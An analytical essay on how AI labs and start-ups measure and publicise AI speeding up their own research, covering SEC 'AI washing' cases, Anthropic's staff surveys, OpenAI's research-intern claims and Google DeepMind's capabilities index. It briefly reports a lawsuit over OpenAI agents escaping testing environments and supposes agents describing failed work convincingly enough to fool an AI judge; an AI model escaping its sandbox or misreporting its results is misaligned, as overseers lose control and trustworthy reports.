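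Silence is usually lawful as well. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, while a half-truth can. A company that publishes no measure of how much AI speeds up its research therefore does not violate that provision, though another law may require disclosure. It could violate the provision if it published three flattering measures and hid seventeen bad ones.

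Socher's remark that the advantage "will compound" is a forecast. Dean's tenfold figure is harder to classify because it is a number describing the present. If no metric supported it, an investor who relied on it might have a legal claim. But a plaintiff would have to show which metrics Dean meant and what "elsewhere" referred to. The post also appeared only after the round closed. No public evidence shows that either statement is false.

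The SEC has punished companies that were easier to catch. Its term for false or inflated claims about AI is *AI washing*, and it settled its first two such cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had told clients that its AI used their spending and social-media data to choose investments. It had no such system, and it kept making similar claims after admitting as much to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings. (The SEC brought both cases under the rules for investment advisers, which are stricter than Rule 10b-5 in some respects.)

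In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and its poor finances.

In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC also sued him. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help. According to the indictment, the true rate of automation was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were filling in the orders by hand.

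In all four cases, investigators could check the claim against a simple fact, such as whether the software or a worker had placed the order. There is no such fact for research acceleration, since researchers at the same company can honestly disagree about its size. The law therefore deters companies from inventing a figure much more strongly than from choosing a flattering measure. The fines in the settled cases were also tiny compared with the sums that AI start-ups now raise, although the threat of prison is a stronger deterrent for a founder.

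### Whether expert investors remove the motive

One objection is that exaggeration earns nothing because professional investors see through it. Hinton and LeCun can judge a claim about AI research as well as anyone, and a venture firm can ask to see the experiments before it invests. Such scrutiny probably limits how much a founder can exaggerate in a private meeting.

But an investor can doubt a claim and still pay more because of it, since the possible returns are so large. Huxiu's summary of the Tian interview describes them as astronomical if automated research works. Ignoring later share sales and the years of waiting, a 0.5% chance of owning a company worth $1 trillion is worth $5 billion, which is more than Recursive's valuation. An investor could therefore be almost certain that Recursive will fail and still think the price fair. If a claim then raised that chance by half a percentage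 point, to 1%, the company's value would double to $10 billion.

Some investors may also profit even if the claim is wrong. Nvidia invested in both Recursive and Mirendil, and it sells the chips such companies need. Alphabet, Google's parent, invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture arm co-led Recursive's round. Yet Google's safety report in October found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Alphabet may have invested only to avoid missing a breakthrough elsewhere, so its investments are weak evidence that it believes research has already sped up.

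Scepticism can even force honest founders to exaggerate. If investors halve every figure they hear, a founder whose AI triples the speed of research has to claim a sixfold speed-up for them to believe the true figure. Solid evidence would solve the problem, but it takes time to produce, and Recursive raised its $650 million before it had published any. Investors' checks can also fail. Nate's backers included professional venture capital firms, and according to prosecutors, they failed to discover that people were doing the work.

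## Anthropic's staff surveys and how large numbers arise without a lie

Anthropic and its staff have given several figures for how much AI helps them, including one between 2 and 3 in November 2025 and one of about 12 by October 2026. Nobody has shown that any of these figures is false, but they are answers to different questions, so they do not form a single trend.

Anthropic came to rely on its staff's opinions because its tests stopped being informative. It used to give each new model a set of research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model, and failing them was clear evidence that a model could not replace a researcher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies a model) that recent models passed nearly all of these tasks. The results therefore no longer showed that a model was unable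 to replace a researcher.

| Date | Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Median 2, mean above 3 | Self-reported productivity with Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 staff, all heavy users |
| February 2026 | Median 2, mean 2.5 | Self-reported productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff |
| April 2026 | About 4 | Self-reported productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | A poll of 130 people on Slack, the office chat system |
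| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | A count of lines |
| October 2026 | About 12 | Self-reported uplift from internal models | Informal Slack polls |

In the November survey, the median answer was 2, but some very large answers pulled the mean above 3. In February, the answers ranged from 1.3 to 8. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up". He was apparently talking about the company's work as a whole, so his estimate and the survey's could both be right.

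Anthropic asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and reported a geometric mean of about 4. A geometric mean limits the effect of very large answers. For answers of 2 and 8 it is 4, while the ordinary mean is 5. Because the baseline was no AI, the figure includes any gains staff had already made with earlier models. If Opus 4.6 had already made them 2.5 times as productive, Mythos Preview added only a factor of 1.6.

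Anthropic's capabilities index had recently bent upwards, and the company had to judge whether AI was the cause. It argued that fourfold productivity meant less than a doubling of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that in some cases the model had only carried out a human's plan.

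A customer could take the figure of 4 as a sign that the model is very useful, and a regulator could take "less than double" as a sign that the model was below the company's acceleration threshold. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic chose the figures with those readers in mind.

The 8 is a count, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The same ratio was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code for it in the previous twelve months as a contributor. If occasional contributors stopped writing code, the average would rise without anyone working faster, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely. The 12 is the least formal of the figures, and Cotra uses it only as a rough check on a calculation.

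### How wrong people can be about their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is still the best evidence on self-reports of this kind because it compared how fast people thought they worked with how fast they actually worked. The 16 developers did 246 tasks and believed AI made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

If the developers meant that tasks took 20% less time, they thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by 1.5 leaves about 2.7, so an error of that size could not account for the whole figure. But the developers were using models from early 2025, and some had little practice with them, so the error may be larger or smaller now.

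METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but the results were inconclusive. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

The problem was who took part and what they worked on. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very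 weak evidence of how much more. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will get harder to run.

### Faster work and more valuable work

People can be right about how much AI speeds them up and still give a misleading figure. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

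The two differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long, but the academic has gained only a small website. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about speed this way.

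Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

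The survey form can also affect the answers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a 2025 staff questionnaire, asked people to estimate what percentage of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier, which is hard to remember accurately. It also began by asking for the respondent's name, and some employees may hesitate to tell their employer that its product barely helps them.

### The dispute over the figure of 4

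Ryan Greenblatt criticised the April figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, mainly because Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity. Greenblatt lists four possible meanings:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now
- how many times larger the company would have to be without AI
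- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does.

Kwa and Cotra use the first meaning when they estimate researcher uplift. Using that meaning, Greenblatt guessed that the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the uplift had really been 4, Greenblatt's forecast of the time until AI fully automates coding would have dropped from four years to about 1.3.

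Greenblatt was also sceptical that doubling overall progress would take ten times as much uplift, or about 40. In Greenblatt's model, two thirds of AI progress comes from research, which speeds up by the uplift to the power 0.55. The other third comes from training models with more computing power and does not speed up at all. An uplift of 4 then gives

⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 1.8.

An uplift of 40 makes progress about 5.4 times as fast, and doubling progress takes an uplift of only 5.3. (Kwa's estimate of 3.5 is lower because it leaves out training.) So if Anthropic's staff were working as if they were four times as fast, the company was already close to doubling its progress. Otherwise, it had published a number that few readers could interpret.

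Anthropic later published more about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the new material in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but they gave it nearly even odds of handling vaguely defined week-long tasks. Staff can probably answer questions like these better than they can estimate a multiplier.

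### A survey that made the risk look low

Staff surveys can also help a company report a small effect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

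METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several features of the survey that could have lowered the answers. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The opening lines described the survey to employees as a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

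Five of the 16 employees at first chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had read only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone. Even if everyone was sincere, following up with only these five could have biased the result. Some of the employees who chose the lowest answer may also have misread the question, and a follow-up might have raised their estimates.

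METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously while humans still directed it, a danger that a question about replacing researchers does not cover.

In April, Anthropic asked 18 employees a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic did not follow up with the employees this time, but wrote that it suspected follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers.

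### From eightfold code to researcher uplift

A count of code avoids the problems of self-reports, but somebody has to convert it into uplift. Kwa's square-root rule, which gives 2.8, assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding, as they did before AI. Kwa also tried a more general model, in which they can move time between coding and other work. It has five quantities:

- β is the share of working time that coding took before AI, which Kwa sets at one half.
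- g is the factor by which AI raises the code a researcher writes per hour of coding.
- σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. Below 1, a researcher needs both, like left and right shoes. Above 1, one can largely replace the other.
- M is the factor by which total code output has risen, which is 8.
- U is researcher uplift.

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Then

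U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

The second equation accounts for code output depending on both how fast people code and how much of their time they spend coding. With σ = 2, the first equation becomes U = ½g + ½ and the second becomes 8 = g²/U. Together they give g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.8 and U about 2.9. At σ = 1 the first formula would require dividing by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the square-root rule.

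| σ | Code per hour, g | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the known value of M limits the possible combinations of coding time and speed. To produce eight times as much code, researchers who now spend little time coding must be coding extremely fast, while those who spend most of their time on it need a much smaller gain per hour. The match is partly luck, since the effect of σ almost cancels out when M is near 7.4 (e²).

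Other assumptions matter far more. Kwa set β at one half because that was roughly the median view among people Kwa had asked. The simple rule gives an uplift of 8^0.3, or 1.9, if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The value of the code is also uncertain. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, gives about 4.4. AI may also speed up throwaway scripts much more than critical code. With both corrections, Kwa's uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the code was also barely worth having, and people would never have written it by hand. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI probably helps with work other than coding.

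Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. He estimates that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 than to 8. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

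Cotra worked backwards from METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and estimated an uplift of about 10. The main step squares the required increase in research findings, which assumes that labour and experiments matter equally.

Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies those weights to Cotra's range of two to three times, before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

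| How much faster findings must come | Uplift if labour's weight is 0.3 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's estimate of roughly 40 is therefore possible, but only with the most extreme combination in the table or a large allowance for harder discoveries. Cotra's estimate of 10 is well within the range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

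Cotra also assumes that the supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as many chips as the old trend implied, the middle figure of 6.3 would fall to about 3. The allowance for harder discoveries raises the figure. It is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it grows the longer the faster pace lasts.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, because people tend to report gains in speed, while the calculation depends on gains in value. If the staff overstated value by as much as METR's 349 respondents seem to have done, their 12 would correspond to between 5.6 and 8, which would still be a very large uplift.

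### One company, five correct answers

Kwa's equations can produce nearly all of these numbers from a single situation. Suppose σ is 0.7 and a company's researchers now write 12.5 times as much code per hour of coding. They spend 32% of their time coding instead of half, so they produce 8 times as much code as before. Their uplift is 2.8. By the rule of thumb that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, the company's research acceleration is about 1.8. If someone asked the researchers how long last week's work would have taken without AI, the correct answer would be 4.7 times as long (0.32 × 12.5 + 0.68).

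Anthropic's figures come from different months and successive models, so better AI probably explains part of the rise from 2 to 12. The imaginary company could report the same rise without better AI. It could truthfully write "twelve times as fast" in a job advertisement and "less than double" in a safety report on the same day.

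## OpenAI's automated research intern, a goal set and judged by one company

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. Nobody outside the company set the standard or checked the result. But in September and November, OpenAI also published figures on how its researchers use AI, and some of these figures make its agents look much less capable than the announcement did.

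### A goal without a pass mark

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the goal in a livestream. Altman said cautiously, "we think it is plausible", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The next goal was a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI had financial reasons to sound ambitious that week. It had just become a public benefit corporation, which opened new ways to raise capital, according to Shah (2025) in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that OpenAI announced the goal alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. Investors are more likely to pay for that many chips if they expect AI running on them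 to do research. OpenAI may still have believed its forecast.

The description of the intern changed over the following year. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a second-hand account of the livestream, Pachocki described a system that would use massive computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. Noam Brown was answering a question about progress towards this goal when he told The Information that he preferred the latest model, GPT-5.6, to a human intern. In September, OpenAI defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of those tasks could take an experienced person several days.

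The September definition doesn't include any requirement that the agent speed up research. An agent can carry out research tasks under human direction without saving time if checking its work takes people as long as doing the work themselves.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a test beforehand. In September it wrote only that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", without naming a threshold for any of them. The choice of threshold would have mattered a lot. OpenAI later estimated that agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in March and 35% in October, so they would have passed a 10% threshold in March but still missed a 50% threshold in October.

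These rates do not refute OpenAI's claim, and almost nothing could, because its definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had assessed its own work and that most of its evidence was about spending.

### What OpenAI measured in September

By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, not what the computing cost OpenAI. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

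The median had been about $150 a day in early July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that it jumped because staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may come from the model's higher price.

If a workday is eight hours, the 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour equal 24.8 hours, about what one agent per researcher would log by running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

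A third figure is more relevant to whether agents can work alone. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs, so the figure doesn't measure how much labour the agents saved.

Some of the best evidence in the September post is about how often researchers asked colleagues for help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Staff had little reason to inflate these numbers, since nobody had set a target for them. The declines suggest that agents removed a real obstacle, although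 only one of many.

### The November follow-up

OpenAI's November report was more detailed. The table combines its main figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), with the spending figures from September.

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
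| Daily AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily AI use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents finished 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems without human help, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. A summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the second result as a 75% failure rate, which overstates the failures because that 75% includes jobs that agents finished with some human help.

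In *Grendel1209's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's charts as showing that agent use had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. A shortage of chips would explain the levelling off. The experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, which a count would not show.

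OpenAI also included its own capabilities index and said it would keep watching capability measures for signs of recursive self-improvement. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), Epoch AI's public index shows that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and have kept a fairly steady pace since. The index therefore shows no second jump in pace in 2026, when OpenAI's researchers began to use agents heavily.

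### Changes in delegation, and an AI judge

The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided doubled in seven months, but the agents may not have become twice as good. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and agents always finish 79% of the monitoring jobs and 25% of the coding jobs. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks in March, the overall rate is

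0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%.

If it makes up half of them in October, the overall rate is 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either job. Such a shift is plausible, since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were using agents much more to monitor runs. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more ambitious work. If the tasks in each time band became harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by applying March's mix of tasks to October's success rates.

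An AI system also judged the outcomes for the September report. It classified a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a LessWrong discussion of the report, *research acceleration the view inside openai*. OpenAI then left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 70%.

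The judge can also be wrong about the tasks it does classify. Suppose agents succeed at 20% of tasks, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but mistakes 10% of the failures for successes. The measured success rate is then 26%. If later agents describe their failed work more convincingly, so that the judge accepts 30% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 42% even though agents still succeed at only 20% of tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and apparently used the new method for both months, so the update alone should not explain the increase. Human checks on a sample from each month would show whether the judge had begun accepting a larger share of failures.

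### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

A survey question in the November report avoids some of these problems. OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

If those were the most they would give up, the answers can be converted into the measures used for Anthropic. A team of 60 people with agents would be worth as much as a team of 100 without them, so researcher uplift would be 100/60, or about 1.7. By Kwa's rule of thumb, that gives a research acceleration of 1.7^0.55, or about 1.3. The answer about computing power implies a smaller acceleration, about 1.17. That is enough to make up for losing 30% of a team's chips, which under the same rule would cut its output to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of what it was.

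Both results are far below what a reader might infer from 3.1 agent-workdays or eight times as much code, and they are still guesses about a hypothetical trade. Some researchers may also have compared frontier agents with older agents rather than with no agents, in which case the total effect of AI would be larger than these results suggest.

### Advertisement or disclosure

The reports are partly advertisements. OpenAI sells Codex, the coding agent that many of its researchers use, and customers who read that these researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day may conclude that Codex is worth buying. Announcing the intern also let OpenAI say it had kept a promise, at a time when it needed people to believe its more ambitious one for 2028.

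But OpenAI also reported that its agents finish only a quarter of one kind of coding job unaided, which an advertisement would be unlikely to mention. In September, it warned that code output is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its activity figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and uses its data to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than popular forecasts assume. Naam's calculations imply that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes.

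Low success rates may put off customers, but they could also reassure regulators, which OpenAI had reason to want. On the day of the November report, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. The report must have been in preparation well before then, so the lawsuit can't explain it. Still, an outsider should not trust the low figures just because they look unflattering, since they may also serve OpenAI's interests.

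One detail in the September post is also awkward for OpenAI in its dealings with regulators. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August, the number of chips running training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of that decline. A regulator could conclude that restricting a single model mostly shifts work to other models, and that only broader limits would slow a company down.

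The disclosure with the greatest downside for OpenAI came later in November, when Pachocki published the *perplexity* of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Helping competitors in this way is a proprietary cost, and a sudden jump is also likely to worry regulators.

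The jump in perplexity need not come from AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR has suggested that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which could also explain why perplexity jumped when the capabilities indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

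On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and described the curve as a response in kind to OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI has also called for rules that would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It did so in September, on the same day that Pachocki appealed for a slowdown, and again in November. Such rules would place little burden on OpenAI at first, because it already collects the data, and they would force rivals to reveal theirs. The burden could grow later, since OpenAI would have to keep publishing even if the figures became embarrassing or alarming. At present it can stop publishing whenever it likes, and in November it gave no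 date for another update.

A rule of this kind would change little if each company could define "research intern" for itself after seeing the results. To prevent that, regulators would have to set the tasks and pass mark and choose the judge in advance. Even without a rule, OpenAI's two reports have made it harder for the company to go quiet, because it can no longer plausibly claim to have nothing to report.

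## Google DeepMind's steady index and its chief's different account

Google DeepMind made two public statements about research acceleration in the autumn of 2026 that seem to contradict each other. On 13 October it reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had run the laboratory since August, credited self-improving AI for its recent progress.

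### What the safety report found

Google published the finding in a 217-page safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The finding takes up about two pages of the part on loss of human control over AI. The report has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for research acceleration.

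The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the report's main figures on code. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, and the share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

The 88% makes AI look less independent, but it doesn't show how much time people saved. Suppose coding used to take half of a project's time, and the other 12% of changes now take no human time at all. If the 88% still take as long as they did before AI, the project moves 1.06 times as fast as it used to. If each of them takes a quarter as long, it moves 1.64 times as fast.

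Google's stronger evidence is its capabilities index, which reportedly covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, while Anthropic's had begun to rise faster. Argon scored above Google's trend line, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. "Organisational investment" is a loose term that could include the cost of building AI agents for researchers, in which case Google's explanation would include some of AI's contribution.

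### How an index turns test scores into a line

Nobody can follow years of progress on a single benchmark, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index solves this by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. If Google's index works in the same way, each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

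score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below it 27%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. A third model scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The third model is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder, and the new model is two units more capable than the old one.

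The newest models are the hardest to place on the index. When a model scores around 50% on a benchmark, one extra percentage point raises its estimated capability by 0.04 units. Going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7 units, so a few mislabelled questions could greatly change a top model's estimate. An index needs plenty of benchmarks that the best model still finds difficult. Otherwise, its latest point may be above or below the line by chance.

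### What Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times

Stephen Morris conducted the interview, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also published in Arabic. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Morris (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed both DeepMind's recent jump in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu added that Google would never completely give up human oversight. The claim about self-improvement is in Morris's words, except for the term "self-improvement". Other outlets then described the strength of that claim differently. The News International called self-improvement "a major factor" in the laboratory's growing capabilities, while Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, called it a significant factor in its improved competitive standing.

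Morris does quote Kavukcuoglu directly on why the laboratory recovered, and that explanation is less dramatic. Kavukcuoglu said that no big change had made DeepMind good overnight. He said it had decided six or seven months earlier what it needed to invest in, and its choices had proved right one by one. He also credited the decade that Alphabet, Google's parent, had spent building its own chips, data centres and models. His explanation is close to the safety report's explanation of Argon's score, so the contradiction is smaller than the headlines suggested.

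Kavukcuoglu had good reasons to sound confident. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had said in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of catching up. Well-known researchers, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, had left. Gemini researchers told Morris they had pinned the SemiAnalysis verdict to their desks as motivation and wanted it withdrawn once Google was back at the top of the rankings.

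### Why the two accounts might differ

Timing explains little of the difference between the two statements. They may cover different periods, since the safety report came out with Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the three Gemini 4 models that followed by 18 November. But even if the 14-points-a-year pace of Epoch AI's index had doubled on the day of the safety report, the index would have gained only 1.8 extra points by the day of the interview.

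An acceleration that began before October is more plausible. The bets Kavukcuoglu mentioned date from about April or May, and AI's part in code changes grew rapidly between April and September. Three months of doubled progress would put a model 3.5 points above the old line on Epoch AI's scale. Argon was above Google's line, which is consistent with either the start of an acceleration or a single unusually large training run.

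Google's next flagship models should help to show which explanation is right. If Argon benefited from a one-off increase in computing power, later models should stay about 3.5 points above the old trend line. If the pace of progress has doubled, the gap should reach 17.5 points one year after Argon. Google would also have to publish how many chips it used, because a continuing increase in computing power could widen the gap too.

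Self-improvement may also mean different things in the two statements. Kavukcuoglu credited a technique that Faisal describes as AI helping people design models, choose settings, generate training data and fix faults. AI could do all of that without significantly speeding up the research process as a whole, which is what Google's finding was about.

Journalists use the term even more loosely. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that keep learning after training. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief, said Google was exploring this idea. At the other extreme, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that AI agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next versions of Gemini.

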